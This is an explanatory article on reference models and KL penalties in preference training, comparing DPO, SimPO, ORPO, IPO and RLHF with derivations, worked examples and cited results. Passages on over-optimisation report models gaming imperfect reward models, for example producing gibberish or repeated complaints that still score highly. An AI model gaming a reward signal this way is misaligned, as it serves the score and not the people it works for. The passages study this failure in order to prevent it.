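# Direct preference optimization with an implicit reference model or none: DPO, SimPO and ORPO

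## What is a reference model for in preference training?

Preference training teaches a language model which responses people prefer. The training data consists of comparisons in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training usually starts from a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. Most methods keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and use it to measure how much the trained model has changed.

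Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) directly penalises the model being trained for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, has no separate penalty and uses the reference model only in a term of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO), both from 2024, use no reference model. This saves memory and computation, but it also removes the starting model from the loss, which raises the question of how much of that model's skill and behaviour remains after training.

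### Responses, probabilities and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

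Here π stands for the model and T for the number of tokens. No term can be above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69, or a probability below one in 10³⁰. Even good responses normally have log-probabilities this low. Preference training works with differences between log-probabilities, comparing one response with another or the same response before and after training.

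Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference fine-tuning adjusts style and tastes that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. SFT raises the log-probability of each example response, but nothing in its loss directly lowers the log-probability of a bad one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset. The dispreferred responses became more likely along with the preferred ones, because SFT had moved the model towards dialogue in general.

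A preference pair contrasts a chosen response y_w with a rejected response y_l to the same prompt x (w for winning, l for losing). The labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time and with their carefully trained labelers about 77% of the time.

To turn such choices into something a model can optimise, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

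P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The model also assumes that preferences are broadly transitive. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences sometimes run in cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

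In RLHF, engineers fit a separate reward model to the pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. It is trained to maximize the probability of the labelers' choices under the formula above.

### Reward minus distance

The obvious next step would be to train the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highest. RLHF instead maximises the reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in the form that the later methods start from:

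maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first part is the average reward of responses sampled from the model in training, π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference model π_ref, and the positive number β sets its weight. A large β holds the model close to where it began, while a β near zero leaves it almost free to chase reward. The definition of the divergence is

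KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can carry out a sum over every possible response, but the expression is also the average log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over responses drawn from π, so a program can estimate it from samples. Common implementations take the difference of log-probabilities at each generated token. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives the reason: this requires storing one probability per position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

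KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction affects which changes the RLHF penalty discourages. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each of them half the probability. If the trained model always picks the first, its KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This is a small penalty for losing one of the two responses. In the other direction, from the reference to the trained model, the divergence would be infinite. Now suppose the trained model always gives a response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is then 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing strange output than at preserving every response the model used to give.

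The KL penalty does protect variety somewhat. Minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of π (a measure of how spread out its responses are) plus the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to those responses. The penalty thus favours output that is both varied and likely under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues give the term two corresponding purposes. It discourages collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

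For a single response, the adjusted reward is r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. If β is 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely as under the reference model loses 0.23 points. Training keeps raising the response's probability only while its reward is high enough to offset the growing deduction.

The reference model also carries information that the reward may lack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately relied on this in their early experiments on writing style, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had labelers judge only whether a continuation was positive or vivid, and used the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

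### What happens without the penalty

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, mostly between responses that resemble the starting model's output. Its scores are roughly right on similar text, but on other text it extrapolates and will score some responses far too high. Training a model to maximise the score will push it towards those responses, because the score doesn't distinguish them from excellent ones.

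Ziegler and colleagues showed an extreme case when they trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model continued very different passages with the same nonsense, which included the words "flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding only an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied. The model needed the reference model to keep its output close to natural language.

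Reward models trained on human preferences fail in a similar way. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models with penalties of different strengths and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One over-optimised model summarised many posts as the same misspelt complaint, often ending in "pls halp".

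These results show that moving far from the reference is dangerous when the reward is imperfect, but not that a KL penalty is the best way to limit that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which made true quality easy to measure at any point in training. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the score on the imperfect reward but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. In that setting, stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have worked about as well.

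How far a model can safely move from the reference model depends on how much preference data was used to learn the reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modelled training as a choice among responses with normally distributed true rewards. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, raising it further adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 extra nats of KL divergence. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The theory gives a practical reason to limit the distance but does not specify how a training method should do so.

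Over-optimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that, like DPO, train directly on preference pairs. Their win rates rose and then fell as the square root of the KL divergence increased, the same kind of curve that earlier work had found for RLHF. The preference pairs are a limited sample of what people want, and a model can overfit them directly.

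### An explicit penalty, an implicit one, or none

RLHF usually relies on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from the model in training, scores them and updates the model. Its KL penalty is explicit and applies to what the model currently produces, so if the model drifts towards an odd phrase that appears nowhere in the preference data, the phrase turns up in the samples and is penalised. The sampling takes a lot of compute, however. Training a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser this way took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days.

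DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling new responses. It compares the log-ratio of the chosen response with that of the rejected one, so its anchor to the reference model is implicit. Raheja and Pochhi argue that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the model before it reaches that solution.

SimPO and ORPO also train on fixed pairs, but neither loss includes π_ref. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and ORPO adds a contrast between the odds of the two responses to ordinary SFT. Even without π_ref in the loss, the model may stay close to its starting point, since a low learning rate or a short run also limits how far it moves. Researchers can still compare the finished model with a saved copy of the original, but the choice of original matters because SimPO normally starts from a model that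 has already had SFT, whereas ORPO performs SFT and preference training in one stage on a pretrained model.

Preference training without a reference model is as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods from 2023, including SLiC-HF and RRHF, whose losses compare the model's own log-probabilities and add an SFT term. Identity preference optimization (IPO), also from 2023, kept DPO's log-ratios but replaced its loss with a squared one to reduce overfitting. ORPO followed in March 2024 and SimPO later that year. By 2025 there were enough variants that Liu and colleagues made the constraint mechanism one of the four dimensions of their classification. In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi made regularisation one of the three dimensions of theirs.

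### The tests used to compare them

Two of the usual tests measure how well a model chats, with another language model as the judge. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe the standard set-up for both:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with answers by GPT-4 Turbo itself, and the result is the percentage that the model wins. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the advantage of long answers.
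- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries and reports a win rate against an earlier version of GPT-4, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Correcting for length can change a result considerably. Meng and colleagues report that Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, whose answers are relatively short, has a raw win rate of 38.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and a length-controlled win rate of 51.1%.

The other two tests have fixed correct answers, and they serve here mainly to detect lost skills:

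- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to medicine, and mostly tests knowledge.

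## Where in DPO is the KL constraint?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, although the loss contains no KL divergence. They solved that objective in closed form, then used the solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model. The constraint enters the loss through the reference model's probabilities, which appear in the rewritten reward.

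### The best model for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is to maximise the average adjusted reward, r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], over responses sampled from π. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

Now take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to one. This gives a new distribution, π*:

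π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β equals log π*(y|x) + log Z(x). Substituting this into the minimisation leaves

minimise KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on π, so training cannot change it. The remaining KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the best possible model is π*.

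At this optimum, every response has the same adjusted reward, β log Z(x). If one response had a higher adjusted reward than another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective.

The formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

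### A prompt with three possible responses

The sum is easy to compute when there are only a few responses. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and only A receives any reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.000027 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.000018 |
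| KL from reference | 0 | | 0.11 | 0.69 |

With β = 1, A's reference probability is multiplied by e, giving 1.359, while B and C stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The total, Z, is 1.859, and dividing by it gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward minus the KL penalty is then 0.62. A model that stayed at the reference would score 0.5, and one that always gave A would score 0.31, because its penalty would be 0.69.

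B and C both lose probability, but the odds between them remain 3 to 2. For any two responses y and y′, the formula gives

π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] · exp( [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] / β )

When two texts have equal rewards, the exponential is one, so the constraint preserves the reference model's odds between them at the optimum. For example, if a reward measures only how cheerful a text is, a garbled text stays as unlikely relative to an equally cheerful fluent one as it was under the reference model.

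Other training objectives can lack this property. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared KL-penalised reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. They proved that the optimum of self-distillation can widen the gap between two equally correct responses. In a small simulation with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of any strength kept both regions. Self-distillation collapsed onto the region to which the starting model gave slightly more probability, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

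Preserving the odds between responses does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. With β = 0.1, the odds between B and C are still 3 to 2, but together the two appear only about once in 22,000 samples. The objective itself specifies a model that gives A almost every time, so this outcome does not mean the constraint has failed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that when regularisation is weak, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate on few responses.

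β also determines how much extra reward a response needs to offset a low probability under the reference model. If one response is a thousand times less likely than another under that model, its reward must be higher by β log 1000 for the two to become equally likely. That is 6.9 points with β = 1 but only 0.69 with β = 0.1. If their rewards are equal, the first response stays a thousand times less likely at any β.

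### From the optimum to a loss

The formula for π* turns a reward into a model. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, response A has a log-ratio of 0.38 and B and C have log-ratios of −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, recovers the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

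Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Both responses in a pair share the term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log [ π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

This formula contains no reward and no sum over responses. It gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the optimal model and the reference model. The optimal model is unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, π, in its place and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

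L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the same loss that engineers use to fit a reward model for RLHF, with β times the log-ratio in the reward model's place. That quantity is DPO's implicit reward. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model. DPO uses the one among them for which Z(x) equals one. In the example, its rewards are 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62.

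The role of β is easiest to see when the same pair has many labels. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, labelers choose A 73.1% of the time. The average DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability is also 73.1%, which happens when β times the difference in log-ratios equals 1. The difference must therefore be 1 when β = 1 and 10 when β = 0.1. Fitting all three pairs this way reproduces the two optima in the table. Disagreement among labelers keeps the solution at a finite distance from the reference. If every label favoured A, no finite difference would minimise the loss.

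Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that this link between the loss and the KL-constrained optimum also holds for losses other than DPO's. They replaced −log σ with other convex functions, which yields IPO's squared loss and the contrastive part of SLiC as special cases. For each function, the model that minimises the direct loss is the optimal KL-constrained model for the reward that minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. The result concerns global minima, not the path training takes or how close it gets to a global minimum.

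### The reference model as a margin for each pair

The loss looks simpler with the reference model's terms gathered together. Meng and colleagues rewrote it in this form to compare it with SimPO:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ] − γ_ref )

γ_ref = β [ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

DPO uses the reference model only through γ_ref, which is a single number for each pair. Neither the pair nor the reference model changes during training, so γ_ref doesn't either. A program can therefore compute γ_ref for the whole dataset in advance and then remove the reference model from memory.

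In one preference pair, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, so with β = 0.1, γ_ref is −2. In a second pair, these values are reversed and γ_ref is +2. Training starts from the reference model, so both pairs begin with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. To reduce either loss to 0.13, the model must raise the chosen response's log-probability by 20 nats relative to the rejected one's. This leaves the two responses equally likely in the first pair and the chosen response ahead by 40 nats in the second. The DPO loss depends only on this relative change, so it is the same for both pairs even though the reference model ranked only the second correctly.

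A model can therefore do well on the DPO loss while still finding many rejected responses more likely than the chosen ones. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. On held-out pairs, they counted how often the implicit reward put the chosen response first, and how often the model's own probability did:

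| Model | Implicit reward correct | Model probability correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

With β at the common value of 0.1, the implicit reward ranked the pairs fairly well, but the model's probabilities ranked them no better than chance. Lower values of β let the model move far enough to reverse more of the reference model's orderings. Meng and colleagues found a similar gap on training data when they compared average log-probabilities per token, with only about half of the pairs in the right order after DPO. They regard this as a defect because the model generates text from its probabilities, not from log-ratios. Under the original objective, though, this is how the constraint should behave, because a modest preference for one response should not overturn a large difference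 in the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two.

The margin also offsets differences in length, because length lowers the log-probability under both models and the subtraction removes most of this shared effect.

Each pair already has its own margin, so we might expect adding a constant one to do little. When Meng and colleagues added one, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 15.1% to 15.2% for a Mistral model fine-tuned on public data, and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

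### What the reference model does to each update

Training changes a model's parameters step by step, moving each time against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write m for the margin between the two implicit rewards, the whole expression inside σ. The loss on one pair is then −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). Differentiating m with respect to the model's parameters removes γ_ref, because it is a constant. The gradient is therefore

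∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The bracket points the update towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response, and it depends only on the model being trained. The reference model appears only in σ(−m), a number between zero and one that scales the update. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, therefore describe the reference model as a "data weight adjuster".

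At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The reference model does not yet affect how the pairs are weighted. The first update raises the probability of every chosen response and lowers that of every rejected one, all with the same weight.

In DPO, the weight on a pair of responses falls as the margin grows, to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It rises above 0.5 if the rejected response gains on the chosen one. Keeping the weights equal can make the model's output degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when".

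A weight of this kind could also shrink without a reference model, but the pairs would not all start with the same weight. For the two pairs above, dropping γ_ref would give initial weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so training would concentrate on the pair that the model had in the wrong order.

The gradient also shows how β controls the model's distance from the reference. For the weight to fall to 0.007, the log-ratios must differ by 50 nats when β is 0.1 and by 500 when β is 0.01. A small β therefore lets each pair contribute to the gradient for much longer. But the weight never becomes negative, so a pair never pushes the model back towards the reference. Only other pairs with conflicting labels can do that. By contrast, as Tang and colleagues point out, IPO's squared loss has its minimum at a fixed difference in log-ratios. If the model overshoots, the gradient changes sign and reduces the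 difference.

If the reference model serves to set weights, it need not be the model that training starts from. Pan and colleagues tested this by training a model with DPO or SimPO, then training the original model again with DPO on the same pairs, using the result of the first run as the reference. The second run still used the DPO loss, but its implicit constraint was now relative to a model already trained on preferences. The weights therefore differ between pairs from the first step. With β = 0.1, a pair on which the first run had widened the chosen response's lead by 20 nats starts with a weight of 0.88, while one on which the lead had shrunk by 10 nats starts at 0.27. In experiments with Llama 3.2 models of 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion, the second run improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points and Arena-Hard win rates by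 2.6.

### A penalty on the model's own outputs

An explicit KL penalty affects training in another way. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give its exact gradient:

∇KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) · ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

Moving against this gradient lowers the probability of responses that have risen most relative to the reference model and raises the probability of those that have fallen. The reference model now affects the direction of the update as well as its size. At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, so the penalty has no effect. It strengthens as the model moves away from the reference, whereas the weight on a DPO pair is already nonzero at the first step and shrinks as the margin widens.

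An obvious way to estimate this gradient from samples fails. If a program adds the sampled log-ratio to the loss and differentiates it while treating the samples as fixed, the result averages to zero, so the penalty appears in the code but has no systematic effect on the model. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems this way, several runs became unstable. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward instead, as RLHF with PPO traditionally does, gives the correct gradient on average, and training was stable in their experiments.

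Tang and colleagues found a term in the DPO loss that resembles such a penalty. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. While the model is still close to the reference, the loss is approximately

L_DPO ≈ log 2 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ²

The linear term favours the chosen response, and the squared term penalises any difference between the two log-ratios. The gradient of the true KL divergence can also be written in squared form, as the average gradient of half the squared log-ratio over responses sampled from the current model. DPO averages its squared term over the responses in the dataset instead.

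Both penalties are minimized when the model matches the reference, but they can behave differently elsewhere. Tang and colleagues illustrated this with a distribution made of three bell curves, which they shifted sideways from an identical reference. The squared penalty, computed on a fixed data distribution, had several local minima, some far from the reference. Minimizing that penalty could therefore leave a model stuck in one of these minima with a large KL divergence.

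In the three-response example, suppose the dataset compares only A with B. With β = 1, the optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108, and its KL divergence is 0.11. Another model gives them probabilities of 0.082, 0.018 and 0.9, and its KL divergence is 1.15. Both models have the same DPO loss because the odds between A and B are the same. Training with an explicit KL penalty would sample C most of the time from the second model and lower its probability. DPO could correct that model only if the dataset also contained comparisons with C.

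## Does the DPO loss keep a model near its reference in practice?

In the three-response example, a model could put 90% of its probability on C without raising the DPO loss, because no comparison in the data includes C. For the two responses that are compared, the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios, so both log-ratios can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

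### Two models with the same loss

Take β = 0.1 and a pair for which the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. Two training runs could end like this:

| | Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −60 | −65 | −50 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −50 | −85 | −70 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | −5 | +10 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −35 | −20 |
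| Margin | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The chosen response is about 148 times less likely under model 1 than under the reference model, and about 22,000 times more likely under model 2. Yet both models have the same loss on this pair, and the pair's next update has the same weight, 0.047. The drop in the chosen response's probability under model 1 is called likelihood displacement, and it is common in practice.

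The table doesn't show either model's KL divergence from the reference, which is an average over everything the model might write. A log-probability of −50 corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so these two responses contribute almost nothing to that average, and it depends almost entirely on the other responses. DPO affects those only indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for every response.

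Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out what a low loss guarantees. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the trained model than under the reference model. A standard result for losses of this type shows that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore lowers this accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. Both models in the table pass this test, but as Wills and colleagues note, this ratio can improve while both responses lose probability. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, raise the same objection to SimPO, whose loss also depends on a gap between two responses.

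### When every label agrees

In the derivation of DPO, β determines how far the optimal model is from the reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that β loses this effect when people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can match such preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by β still leaves it infinite, so the optimal model gives the losing response zero probability at every value of β.

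People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their labels can still be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a single label will favour it with probability 0.8, and three labels will all favour it with probability 0.51. When the labels all agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The version of UltraFeedback commonly used for DPO has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so every pair in it looks unanimous.

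With such data, β sets only how far the model must move to reach a given loss. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops after at most a few passes through the data, and because updates for one pair can partly undo those for another. Pan and colleagues instead describe the shrinking updates as the reference model increasingly constraining the trained one.

RLHF learns from the same labels as DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that its separate reward model makes it more robust. Engineers regularise reward models, so the models underfit unanimous labels and the KL penalty has only a finite reward to offset. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

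They demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair. Response A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 updates, DPO had converged to always choosing A at every value of β they tried. They also report that if a response never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero regardless of β. This case matters more for language models because a typical rejected response appears in the data only once.

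Their remedy was IPO. It replaces the log-odds of a preference, which have no upper limit, with the probability of the preference, which cannot exceed one. With ρ again standing for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss on a pair is, up to a constant factor,

L_IPO = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )²

The target gap is 5 nats when β is 0.1 and 50 nats when β is 0.01. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and every label favours the first, the optimal IPO model gives that response a probability of 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1. The probability approaches one half as β increases. In the three-response test, IPO also stayed near the reference when β was large. These were toy problems without a language model, but they isolate the cause well.

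*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for limiting the gap between two responses but not how far each one moves. Both models in the table above have a gap of 30 nats, which is exactly IPO's target when β = 1/60, so both would have an IPO loss of zero.

### Responses missing from the data

Like DPO, IPO can't control a response that appears in none of the comparisons, such as C in the three-response example. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO's optimum is unique only if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce.

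Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used this weakness to prove a difference between RLHF and methods that train on fixed pairs. Their argument concerns coverage, or how well a dataset's responses represent those a trained model might give. They assume the dataset's responses come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that no candidate model makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does.

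Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model never produces the third, so the data never include it. Suppose the implicit rewards DPO learns for the first two are both too low by a small amount e. The probability of each is then exp(−e/β) times its optimal value. Probabilities must sum to one, so the rest goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third response 9.5% of the probability. With β = 0.01, the same error gives it 63%. The reference model gives this response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, because the loss depends on the difference between the two rewards and both are too low by the same amount.

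A real language model gives every response nonzero probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If the third response had a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, moving 9.5% of the probability to it would add about 9 nats to the divergence.

A similar argument applies to IPO, but not to RLHF as long as the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, say from −R to R. The optimal RLHF model must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its average reward can be at most 2R higher than the reference model's, so its KL divergence can be at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This bound is loose and requires the scores to stay in range, which engineers can enforce by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

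The main objection to the coverage argument is that it assumes each response's probability can change independently. In a neural network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Song and colleagues show that when responses share features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a good response that was missing from the data. Incomplete coverage therefore need not cause a failure, but it makes the result depend on how the network generalises, and no term in the loss corrects bad generalisation.

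They tested the effect of adding such a term. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), combines the DPO loss with an explicit KL penalty, which it estimates from fresh samples of the model's own output. The samples need no preference labels. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | KL from reference | Win rate |
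|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the DPO models had moved at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token from the reference. This is a long way for a method derived from a KL-constrained objective. The explicit penalty reduced the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, but it remained substantial. Win rates also improved, which suggests that much of the extra movement under DPO was not useful.

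*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that trains several models on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically, favouring responses on which they agree. In a simplified setting that treats each response separately, the method's guarantee needs the data to cover only a single policy (a model viewed as a way of choosing responses). The corresponding guarantee for DPO needs coverage of all policies.

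### How β affects performance

The theory suggests that β gives only loose control over the distance from the reference model. To test how much the choice of β matters in practice, Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model from the ranking experiment and Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, for up to three passes through UltraFeedback. For each value of β, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns show how often Tulu 2 ranked the chosen response first on held-out pairs, by its implicit reward and by its own probability.

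| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 implicit reward correct | Tulu 2 probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output | 75.0% | 68.0% |

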